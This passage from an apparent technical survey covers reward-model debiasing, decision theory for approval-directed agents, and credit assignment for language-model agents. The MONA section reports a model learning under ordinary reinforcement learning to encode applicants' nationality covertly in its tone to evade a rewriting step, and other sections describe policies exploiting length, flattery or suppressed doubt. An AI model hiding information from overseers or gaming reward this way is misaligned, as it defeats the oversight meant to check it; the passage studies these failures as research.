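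Another way to remove a named feature is to edit the reward model after training. Fein and colleagues average the model's internal representations of answers with the feature, do the same for answers without it, and remove the direction of the difference from every representation before scoring. This reduced the effects of length and expressions of doubt. Removing several directions together lowered average accuracy on a benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for flattery, because it made the model favour agreement less even when the user was right.

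### When length goes with quality

The independence penalty can create an error even if length has no effect on approval. Suppose a complete answer earns 2 points and length earns none, but 90% of long answers are complete, compared with 10% of short ones. Correct scores then average 1.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones. Padding an answer wouldn't change its score, so these scores are counterfactually invariant, but they are not independent of length, and the penalty would push the model away from them. Wang and colleagues' derivation excludes this case by assuming that the part of a response unaffected by length is also unrelated to it. That assumption may fail in real data, because careful writers may produce answers that are both longer and more complete.

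A reward model could make the two averages equal by subtracting 1.6 points from every long answer. A complete long answer would then score 0.4 and a complete short one 2, so the model would predict that people choose the short one 83% of the time, although they have no preference between the two. The conditional version reduces this problem to the extent that chosen answers are already similar in quality.

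Length can also be useful in itself. Since the best length depends on the task and the reader, no single penalty suits every answer.

Tests designed to detect a preference for length may miss overcorrection. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs in which people voted for the shorter answer, and the other answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get all 1,000 right. To detect both errors, a test must also include pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

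### Changing length and content separately

Developers can also add edited answers to the training data so that some pairs differ only in length and others only in content. Fein and colleagues' three maths answers roughly do this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use the first kind of pair for training. In their method, counterfactual data augmentation, a language model exaggerates one feature of an answer, such as its length or use of jargon. They label the exaggerated version as worse, add the pair to existing preference data, and train the reward model further. This reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

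The researchers, rather than raters, decided which version was worse. Most people would probably agree that padding an answer with empty phrases makes it worse, but not that adding a list does. In a sample of the original training data, when only one answer contained a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. Labelling the version with a list as worse would contradict that preference. Even for padding, always labelling the longer version as worse teaches a reward model to penalise length, whereas labelling the two versions as tied would teach it that length doesn't matter.

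### A model that separates the features itself

Most of these methods require developers to name the nuisance in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes a method, CausalRM, that tries to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. A language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h.
2. An encoder produces two shorter lists from h: a "causal" list of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list of 512.
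3. The reward model calculates the score from the causal list alone.
4. A decoder tries to reconstruct h from both lists, so that information the score doesn't need has somewhere to go.
5. A second scorer, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from the non-causal list.

The encoder learns to minimise

preference loss + 0.001 × (information cost of both lists) + 0.001 × reconstruction error − 0.05 × adversary's loss.

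The information cost is a KL divergence that measures how far each list departs from random noise. The minus sign means the encoder's objective improves when the adversary predicts badly. Training normally adjusts every part of a network to reduce the prediction error. Gradient reversal implements the minus sign by reversing that adjustment between the adversary and the encoder. The adversary therefore gets better at finding information about people's choices in the non-causal list, while the encoder gets better at removing it.

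The researchers compared CausalRM with an ordinary reward model and two others. GoalRM trains its internal representation to distinguish good from bad responses, and InfoRM compresses h into a single list. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right response, and how often policies trained on it solved maths problems. "New" means datasets not used for training.

| | Ordinary | GoalRM | InfoRM | CausalRM |
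|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, maths | 67.9% | 68.3% | 66.1% | 70.1% |
| Reward model, new maths | 83.0% | 82.2% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Reward model, dialogue | 70.6% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 72.3% |
| Reward model, new dialogue | 59.7% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Policy, maths | 67.8% | 72.5% | 48.0% | 74.0% |
| Policy, new maths | 83.1% | 88.5% | 49.9% | 89.6% |

CausalRM came first in every row, although GoalRM's policies were within 1.5 percentage points of CausalRM's. InfoRM's policies did badly partly because they often stopped giving their final answers in the required format.

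The differences were larger in the robustness tests. The researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, then tested the reward models on dialogue where the phrase was equally common in both. Compared with training on clean data, this lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by 1.7. CausalRM's accuracy was 70.6%, higher than that of ODIN (66.7%) and the MMD penalty (67.1%), even though the researchers had specified which feature those two methods should ignore. On maths, CausalRM's scores varied less with length than those of either method.

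In the last test, the researchers changed a feature that should matter, replacing the final answer in correct maths solutions with a wrong one and leaving the rest alone. CausalRM's score fell in 86% of cases, compared with 65% for the ordinary reward model. This test is better evidence than the labels on the two lists, because it shows how the score responds to an edit.

### What "causal" means in these methods

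CausalRM's training objective doesn't distinguish causes from correlates. Length and flattery are a problem because they help predict people's choices, so the adversary pushes them out of the non-causal list. This may leave them in the list that determines the score. The information penalty limits what that list can hold, but it applies equally to causes and correlates.

The paper proves that the causal features can be recovered, up to a relabelling, if the data come from several environments in which the correlates vary but the causes keep the same effect on reward. The proof also requires the learned causal features to have the same distribution in every environment, but the training objective has no term that compares environments. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the robustness that CausalRM shows in experiments.

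In the other methods, the developer largely decides which features count as spurious. RRM treats any feature that doesn't depend on the prompt as an artefact, but correct spelling is such a feature and it improves almost any answer. Wang and colleagues say their method learns "true" causality, and explain in a footnote that "true" means what the user believes to be true. Such decisions are often reasonable, but the reward model then represents the developer's standards instead of the causes of people's approval.

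### Removing one correlate can strengthen another

Developers can only name the nuisances they know about. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show what may happen with the rest. They trained a small language model with a good reward model and subtracted up to 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. At the strongest penalty, compared with none:

- Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens.
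- The confidence that the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.
- Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages expressions of doubt, which reward models already score too low. They call the result reward bias substitution, meaning that the policy stops exploiting one correlate and relies more on another.

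A developer who tested only the reward model would have missed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The result of training also depends on the starting model, so training with the same reward model can improve one policy and damage another.

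They also retested a published method that adjusts scores for length after training. Across all prompts together, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But when a policy learns which answer to give, the comparisons that matter are between answers to the same prompt. Among those answers, the adjusted scores of all four leading reward models fell with length, and for three of the models the correlation was stronger than before the adjustment.

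Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. For twelve of them, researchers reported better policies but did not check systematically for changes in other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training policies from at least two different starting models and measuring the length, confidence and flattery of their responses as well as their correctness. These tests wouldn't reveal an unwanted feature that nobody had thought to measure.

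### A real cause of approval can still mislead

Suppose a repair to the reward model succeeds completely. An AI assistant now handles the server alerts and writes a report on each one. Reviewers give a ticket 2 points if the fault cleared and, without meaning to, half a point for a long report and half a point for a flattering one. The repaired model ignores length and flattery, so its score reflects only what the reviewers meant to reward. Changing "the fault persists" to "the fault cleared" in a report raises the score by 2 points, as it would the reviewers' rating.

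Such a reward model can still blame the assistant for an outcome the assistant did not cause. If the assistant escalates a severe fault and the engineer fails to fix it, the ticket loses 2 points. On a server where engineers always try a restart first, the assistant's choice made no difference, because restarting the server itself would have failed too. Rewriting the report changes only what the reviewers read, so it can't reveal what would have happened if the assistant had restarted the server.

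The repair also does not remove the confounding in the original log. A reward model trained on that log to score the assistant's choice before the result is known will still give restarting a higher score.

A developer could classify the result as a nuisance and make the scores independent of it. The assistant would no longer lose points for faults that nobody could have cleared, but the reward model also could not learn from results that escalation clears severe faults more often than restarting does. To use the result without being misled, the developer needs to know how the assistant's choice changes the chance that a fault will clear.

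## Scoring an action by what it reveals or by what it brings about

A developer could score each action by its expected result, before anyone knows how it turned out, so that an assistant would lose no points for bad luck. This expected result can be evidential or causal. Let U be the value of what happens, such as 1 if a fault clears and 0 if it doesn't. The evidential expected value, E[U | a], is the average of U among cases in which the agent takes action a. The causal expected value, E[U | do(a)], is the average of U if someone sets the action to a from outside. For restarts in the server log, the evidential value is 0.84 and the causal value is 0.60.

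Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asks whether an approval-directed agent ends up guided by what its actions reveal or by what they bring about. Paul Christiano proposed this kind of agent in 2014. It takes whichever action it expects an overseer to score highest, instead of pursuing a result in the world directly. Oesterheld uses it as a model of reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the overseer. The overseer has to choose one kind of expected value to calculate the score, and the agent has to choose one to predict it. Newcomb's problem, from philosophy, is the standard example of a case where the choice matters.

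### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. The person knows all this and knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

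Using the same accuracy, Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, calculates the evidential values:

- E[U | one box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- E[U | both boxes] = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

For the causal values, let p be the probability that the million is in the box. The choice comes too late to affect p:

- E[U | do(one box)] = p × $1,000,000
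- E[U | do(both boxes)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking one box, and causal decision theory recommends taking both.

Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right. Defenders of evidential theory point out that people who take one box usually leave with a million, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the predictor gave the two groups different options. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares the two groups to airline passengers. People in business class are richer than people in economy, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. The textbook also describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and would advise taking both boxes whatever was in it.

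Evidential reasoning looks more attractive when an agent faces a copy of itself. *Can you control the past?* considers a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs that receive the same inputs. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Neither can affect the other, but they are certain to make the same choice, so if one cooperates, the other does too. Such cases may become common, because developers can run many copies of one AI system. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce language-model agents to cooperate.

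MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that an altruist who thinks causal theory is more likely to be correct should still follow evidential theory when the two conflict, as a hedge.

### When more knowledge removes the conflict

In many ordinary cases, the two theories conflict only if the agent ignores something it knows. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene might cause both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose they had been right, and smoking itself were harmless. In the textbook's example, smoking is worth 1 point, cancer is worth −10, and the probability of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. The evidential value of smoking is then −7, compared with −2 for not smoking. Evidential theory therefore seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure because smoking is evidence of a higher risk of cancer.

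Defenders of evidential theory reply that people can notice their own desires. This is called the tickle defence, because it assumes that the gene produces a desire, or "tickle", that the agent can feel. Once the agent takes the tickle into account, smoking provides no further evidence about cancer. Suppose 80% of people who feel the desire get cancer, whether or not they act on it. For them, smoking has a value of −7 and abstaining −8, so the theory also recommends smoking.

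The defence requires self-knowledge that an agent may lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that people may not know what they want, or how their desires lead to their choices. It is also controversial whether the defence works for Newcomb's problem. Brian Skyrms modelled a person who deliberates by evidential theory and whose choice becomes weaker evidence as they become surer of it. He found that this person can get stuck in indecision. In Huttegger's model, the person keeps reflecting until the choice provides no further evidence about the box, and then takes both boxes. But the person may not be able to reach that point if the predictor knows more than they do about how they decide.

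### Whose reasoning decides

Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows and scores each action by the expected value of U. The analysis covers two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent received. In the other, the money secretly goes towards something the overseer values, and the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. The overseer and the agent can each use either kind of expected value, so there are eight cases:

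| Agent's reasoning | Overseer's reasoning | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Both boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Both boxes | One box |
| Causal | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |

If the overseer sees the money, the score is the amount received. The agent then faces the original problem, and its own reasoning determines what it chooses.

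If the overseer sees only the action, the overseer's reasoning determines what the agent chooses. An evidential overseer gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there gives 500,000 for taking one box and 501,000 for taking both. The agent knows these scores in advance and picks the action with the higher one, however it reasons about the boxes itself.

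Once the agent has taken both boxes, even a causal theorist agrees that $101,000 is the best estimate of what it got. But scoring actions by such estimates would lead the agent to take one box, which a causal overseer considers a mistake. To get the agent to take both boxes, the overseer has to give scores that are inaccurate estimates of what it got.

### Why the results hold

The proofs use the law of total expectation, which implies that nobody can expect new evidence to move their estimate in a particular direction. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 70%, the forecasts they might give after seeing more data must also average 70%.

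Let R be the score and o what the overseer observes about the world. When o reveals the money, knowing the action adds nothing:

E[U | a, o] = E[U | o] = E[U | do(a), o].

Both kinds of overseer therefore give the same score. The agent doesn't know the observation o yet, so it averages the score over the possible observations. An evidential agent weights them by their probabilities given a, so by the law of total expectation, E[R | a] = E[U | a]. A causal agent weights them by their probabilities given do(a), and gets E[R | do(a)] = E[U | do(a)].

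When the overseer sees only the action, the score depends on the action and perhaps on private information about how to calculate it. In Oesterheld's model this information is unrelated to the action. Nothing else connects the action to the score, so

E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a].

How the agent reasons thus makes no difference. Averaging over the private information gives E[U | a] if the overseer is evidential and E[U | do(a)] if the overseer is causal.

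Between these two extremes, an overseer may base its score on both the action and partial information about its results. Oesterheld then recommends making sure that the agent and the overseer reason in the same way. The proofs cover single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, but not how it learned to understand it.

### Scoring before the result is known

If developers want the overseer's reasoning to determine whether actions are scored by what they reveal or by what they bring about, they should therefore have the overseer score each action before learning anything new about the world. Oesterheld notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning.

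Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, also recommend withholding results, but their reason is that an agent may achieve them in ways the overseer wouldn't approve of. Their method trains the agent to choose each step to maximise only that step's score, which includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later.

In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. When the model was trained with MONA, changing the nationality did not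 affect its decisions.

The researchers then replaced the overseer's forecast with an actual result, obtained by letting a frozen copy of a model make the loan decision. The model being trained went back to encoding nationality in its tone. Hindsight feedback can discourage a chatbot from giving false reassurance in a single answer, which MONA cannot, but unlike MONA, it can also reward a hidden strategy that produces good results.

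### A reward model as the overseer

Oesterheld doesn't discuss reward models trained on logged data, but we can reasonably infer from the paper that such a model acts as an evidential overseer if it predicts results from actions alone. Training fits it to the average result of each action in the log, which is E[U | a]. A policy that maximised the scores learned from the server log would restart the service even if it could work out the true effects of both actions, because it would use that knowledge only to predict the score. Such a reward model could penalise any precaution that people take mainly when they expect trouble.

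However, this isn't a fair example of evidential decision theory. The reward model mistakenly applies correlations from the operator's restarts to the policy's. The operator's restarts are evidence that a fault is mild, but the policy can't see severity, so its restarts carry no such evidence. An evidential theorist who understood this difference would estimate that the policy's restarts clear 60% of faults, just as a causal theorist would.

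If the policy observes severity, the reward model needs severity as an input too. Otherwise the policy will restart even when it observes that a fault is severe, and Oesterheld's assumption that the overseer knows everything the agent knows will not hold. If severity is the only confounder, the two expected values agree once the reward model conditions on it. This is much the same idea as the tickle defence.

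If actions were scored by their actual results instead, the policy's choice would depend on how it learned. A policy that tried both actions at random on new alerts would find that escalating works better, but one that estimated its chances from the operator's log would still restart.

### When others react to the policy

Trying actions at random works for the server because faults don't depend on what the policy usually does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies cases where the environment does react to the policy. Suppose self-driving cars choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which a car has chosen, and the careful days may look better because they have fewer accidents. But if the cars always drive carefully and everyone knows it, people may start cutting them off. The experiment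 then overstates how well always driving carefully will work.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the agent will take one box, and puts 10 points in the opaque box with that same probability. The transparent box contains 5 points. Taking one box therefore earns 10q points on average, and taking both earns 10q + 5. The average for the whole policy is

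q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q.

The best policy is always to take one box, which earns 10 points.

Bell and colleagues consider value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. A learner that almost always takes only the opaque box earns about 10 points each time, but about 15 on the rare occasions when it takes both boxes. It therefore starts taking both more often, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. Eventually, taking only the opaque box earns nothing and taking both earns 5. Taking both is still better by 5 points, so the learner keeps doing it, although it now earns half as much as before.

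They prove a general result about such learners. If the estimates become accurate whenever the policy settles down, the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that every action the policy takes is the best one available given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. (A learner that stops exploring may settle on one box, because it never finds out that taking both would earn more.)

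Reinforcement learning does not always follow causal decision theory. If the predictor forecasts each individual choice with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate, the average payoffs a learner observes are the evidential values. With 90% accuracy, it would see about $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, and would learn to take one. *Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that repeating whatever has worked best leads to evidential decision theory. In early experiments, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) likewise found that basic learning algorithms chose the action with the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, and suggested looking to causal decision theory where that is undesirable.

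Some learners never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, a person chooses between two cities and dies if Death has predicted the choice correctly. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate can't do this, so it can't converge. Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem in which even learners whose choices shift more gradually as their estimates change never settle.

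One possible remedy is to estimate the average reward of a whole policy instead of a single action. The estimate for careful driving would then include how other drivers respond to cars that always drive carefully. Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical this is.

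## Assigning credit to steps and to agents

Value-based learners estimate how much reward each action leads to. Policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, can adjust the policy directly without such estimates. They provide the best argument that training needs no explicit notion of blame. These methods make every action in a successful run more likely and every action in a failed run less likely. This includes actions that did not affect the result, but these errors cancel out over many runs.

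### How luck averages out

Let π(a | s) be the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and let R be the reward at the end of a run. After each run, training changes the policy's parameters θ by

α × (R − b) × (sum over the run's steps of ∇ log π(a | s)).

The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action taken more likely, α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward.

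Suppose a policy handles server alerts one at a time, with no information about their severity, and chooses between escalating and restarting by coin flip. The reward is 1 if the fault clears and 0 otherwise. Escalating clears 72.5% of all faults and restarting clears 60%, so the average reward is 0.6625. If θ is the log-odds of escalating, the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability with respect to θ is +0.5 after an escalation and −0.5 after a restart.

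| Action | Fault cleared | How often | Change in θ, as a multiple of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Yes | 36.25% | +0.169 |
| Escalate | No | 13.75% | −0.331 |
| Restart | Yes | 30% | −0.169 |
| Restart | No | 20% | +0.331 |

In almost 44% of cases, the update makes escalation less likely, although it is the better action. But the average change is +0.031, a quarter of escalation's 12.5-point advantage. The policy therefore learns to favor escalation, even though no one finds out whether a restart would have fixed a particular fault.

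The average is causal because of how the policy chooses. It uses only s and its own random numbers, so nothing else that affects the reward can have influenced the choice. Therefore

E[R | s, a] = E[R | s, do(a)].

A policy that samples its own actions is in effect running a randomised trial. The baseline doesn't bias the trial if it doesn't depend on the action, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and the baseline's effects on the different actions therefore cancel out on average. Richard Sutton and colleagues showed this in 1999. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) infers from their result that a baseline can change which steps seem to deserve the most credit without changing what the policy learns on average.

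### What the argument requires

The argument assumes that the reward measures the right thing rather than, say, the length of a report. It also assumes that nobody reacts to patterns in the policy's behavior, as the other drivers did to the self-driving cars.

Reused data are a more common problem. New runs are expensive, so developers often train on runs that an earlier policy or a person produced. A standard correction, importance weighting, divides each logged result by the probability of the action taken, so that rare choices count for more. This works if the server log records severity. The operator escalated only 10% of mild faults, so each of those escalations counts ten times, and the estimates match the interventional success rates. If the log omits severity, the operator seems to have chosen each action half the time, so all the weights are equal and restarting still looks better.

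*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey, notes that comparisons from logs require unconfoundedness and positivity, as preference data do. The unrecorded severity violates unconfoundedness.

Agents that consult their own logs risk the same error. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models histories of actions and scores. Swapping the scores between actions changed the models' choices, while moving intact records to new positions did not. When agents planned a series of experiments, altered scores worsened their final results even though the agents could take fresh measurements.

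### One reward for a hundred decisions

Learning can be very slow even when the reward is sound and the policy chooses its own actions. Suppose there are 100 kinds of fault and one of each occurs in every shift. The policy chooses separately for each kind, again by coin flip and with the same success rates, but the only feedback is the total number of faults cleared. Learning whether escalating is better for one kind of fault then requires detecting a difference of 0.125 in a total that varies by almost 5 from shift to shift because of the other 99.

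The table shows roughly how many shifts are needed before the difference is twice its standard error.

| Decisions that share one reward | Shifts needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 225 |
| 5 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 23,000 |

The calculation is the same when separate agents make the decisions and share a reward. Each agent's contribution is then hard to distinguish from the effects of the other agents' luck and choices.

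According to Chenchen Zhang, language-model agents often take from 10 to more than 100 turns per task, and in one software-engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Common training methods give every token in a run the same credit, so if a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins a run, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty.

Some methods compare a group of attempts at the same task and learn nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail. In a small training experiment by Haiyue Zhang, only 7 of 96 groups had any variation in reward.

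### Cheaper estimates of credit

Credit assignment can speed up learning by removing variation that a given action didn't cause. For teams, Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a counterfactual baseline in 2018. It relies on a critic, a model that predicts the team's reward Q from the situation and everyone's actions. One agent's credit is

Q(its action, the others' actions) − average of Q(alternative action, the others' actions),

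where the average follows the agent's own probabilities of choosing each action. Suppose five agents each handle one fault. For an agent that escalates, an accurate critic gives a credit of 0.725 − 0.6625 = +0.0625, whatever the other four do, because their contributions appear in both terms and cancel out. Unlike regret, this compares an action with the agent's usual behaviour instead of with the best available action.

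Despite its name, the counterfactual baseline requires knowing only interventional effects, as regret does. But an inaccurate critic can push the policy in the wrong direction, because the critic replaces the real reward as well as supplying the baseline. In the basic method, a poor baseline only adds noise, since it is subtracted from a real reward.

Hindsight methods measure how much more likely an action becomes once the result is known. When escalation was decided by coin flip, 54.7% of the cleared faults had been escalated, compared with 50% of all faults. The ratio is 1.09, which equals the success rate after escalation divided by the overall success rate. It therefore has a causal meaning only if the difference between those success rates does. In the operator's log, only 39% of the cleared faults were escalated, so the method would assign blame for failures to escalation.

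Researchers usually can't count how often an exact action by a language-model agent led to success. Some instead give a model the outcome and calculate the probability it then assigns to each action. This probability measures how well the action fits the model's predictions for a successful run, which may not match the action's effect on the outcome.

A developer can also give a judge model the whole transcript and have it rate each step. Its ratings may reflect a lot of information about what usually goes wrong, but Chenchen Zhang treats both judges and critics as proxies until someone has checked them against the results of trying alternatives.

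### Imagined and executed alternatives

To try an alternative action, one restores the system to its state just before the original action, replaces that action, and lets the run continue. If both actions start from the same state and the same policy takes over afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. Chenchen Zhang proves this and also shows that a transcript alone may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

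The second proof uses an example that also works for the server. Suppose an agent escalates whenever a warning lamp is on, which is half the time, and restarts otherwise. The transcripts don't mention the lamp, and every fault clears. This is consistent with two different servers:

- On one, escalating always works, but restarting works only when the lamp is off. Escalating is better by 50 percentage points on average.
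- On the other, restarting always works, but escalating works only when the lamp is on. Restarting is better by 50 points.

The transcripts from both servers would be identical, so no judge could tell from them which action deserves credit. Running the alternative a few times would settle the question.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, work out when a transcript is enough to run the alternative. They study teams of language-model agents that communicate through a shared record, and distinguish three situations:

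- **Recorded:** the transcript contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results and the contents of memory. Re-running the team from any point gives unbiased credit.
- **Resampled:** something random is missing from the transcript, but the system can draw it again with the right probabilities. Credit is still unbiased, though noisier.
- **Hidden state:** something else that matters is missing, such as the condition of an outside website. The credit may then be wrong by any amount.

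The warning lamp is hidden state. Chen and colleagues recommend assuming hidden state unless a developer can show otherwise.

The C3 method samples several alternative messages at one point in the transcript, lets the rest of the team finish the task several times after each, and compares each message's average reward with the average for the others. Suppose four messages lead to success in 75%, 50%, 50% and 25% of continuations. The best message's credit is 75% minus the average of the other three, or about 33 percentage points.

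C3 was tested on a pair of agents, one that plans the solution to a problem and one that writes it. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of the messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a separate reference based on 16 continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. Two such references had an only slightly higher correlation with each other, at 0.73. Agents trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on a test of maths problems than agents trained with the stronger of two rival methods.

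Individual credits remain noisy. If a task succeeds half the time, using four messages with four continuations each leaves a typical error of about 29 percentage points in each credit. This error doesn't grow with the number of agents, but the amount of computation does, because every decision needs its own continuations.

Chen and colleagues also warn against measuring an agent's contribution by deleting its message. The agents downstream then receive an input they would not normally see, and their response to it counts toward the credit of the agent whose message was deleted. More runs don't remove this bias. The bias doesn't affect comparisons between messages at the same point, but it can distort comparisons between agents.

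### The same luck

In principle, we can also use a replay to answer the manager's question about the single failed repair. If the server is fully simulated, the program takes the place of the structural causal model's equations. Restoring the saved state and random numbers is abduction, replacing the escalation with a restart is action, and running the program again is prediction.

Replaying a run exactly from a snapshot requires saving the current position in any random number sequence the environment uses. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored identical snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then repeated the original actions. The replays diverged from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time, because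 the snapshots had omitted the position in the random number sequence. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all 24 replays matched the original.

Five copies restored from each snapshot agreed with one another throughout, and the final grade was the same in every case, so neither comparing the copies nor checking the grade would have revealed the error.

Exact replay is necessary for claims about one particular run, but not for estimating an action's average effect, where the random numbers can differ between runs as long as their probabilities are right. Exact replay may be impossible when an agent relies on a model hosted by another company. Even when it is possible, a different action may use more or fewer random numbers, which changes the ones every later event receives. Someone then has to decide which events should get the same random numbers in both runs.

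### An audit of credit for single steps

Running alternative actions makes it possible to check the methods that need less computation, but only if the replays are reliable. Haiyue Zhang tested both the methods and the replays in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, using a language model with 7 billion parameters. The study covered four turns from each of 43 runs, or 172 turns. At each turn, Zhang ran 16 continuations from the model's original action and 16 from each of four alternatives. The original action's credit was its success rate minus the average success rate of the four alternatives. Zhang then repeated the measurement with new random numbers, bringing the total to 27,520 continuations.

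The Pearson correlation between the two sets of credits, which measures how closely they follow a straight line, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the turns, was 0.330. Both were 0.236 with a single continuation per action, so extra continuations raised the Pearson correlation much more than the Spearman correlation.

A likely explanation is that a few turns mattered a lot while most mattered little. Large effects show up in both sets and raise the Pearson correlation, but chance determines the order of the many small ones. Zhang could rule out a zero effect for only 3 of the 172 turns. The ranking was more consistent within single runs, with a median correlation of 0.600, but Zhang could calculate this for only 29 of the 43 runs.

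Zhang also compared the scores that take less compute with an earlier set of replays with three continuations per action. Within each run, scores from a judge model ten times the size of the policy had a median correlation of 0.114 with the replay results, which is weak but unlikely to be chance. Hindsight-based scores had a median correlation of 0.019, indistinguishable from zero. With so few continuations, noise would hide some real agreement. The judge's median rose to 0.775 with 16 continuations, but this comes from only 13 runs, and the uncertainty range extends down to zero.

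A score might still be useful for choosing where to intervene in a failed run. Zhang tested this on 30 failures, using different scores to pick one of the four turns. For each pick, Zhang took the alternative action that had worked best at that turn in the first set of replays and measured its success in the second. When the turn was picked by hindsight score, the alternative succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than the original action rerun at the same turn. Picking the turn where the model had been least confident gave the same gain, largely because both methods led to the same turn in 23 of the 30 cases.

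Much of this gain may come from trying several actions and keeping the best. When Zhang picked turns at random but chose actions the same way, the hindsight score's advantage over random selection was only 3.33 points. The uncertainty range was from 2 points worse than random to 13 points better, so the study doesn't show whether the score found better places to intervene. The study covers one small model in one environment, and larger models may produce better scores.

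### Naming the agent and the step

Developers also want to know which agent made a team fail, so that they can repair it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of language-model agents. The task is to name the decisive error, which the researchers define as follows:

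1. Take a mistake by agent i at step t of a failed run.
2. Replace it with a correct action, leaving the earlier steps as they were and adjusting the later ones "to ensure correctness".
3. If the run now succeeds, the mistake is decisive.
4. If there are several decisive errors, choose the earliest.

This is a but-for test with a rule for choosing among the causes it finds. Taken literally, the second step makes the test too easy to pass. If every later action is correct, fixing the first mistake always leads to success, even if the team had already recovered from that mistake and failed for another reason. Later papers let the run continue on its own after the correction.

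Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs and judging what would have happened in the corrected versions, which nobody ran. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion.

Language models did poorly at reproducing the experts' answers. The table compares the original results with those of a later method, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

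| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Best original method for each task, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.2 reading the whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |

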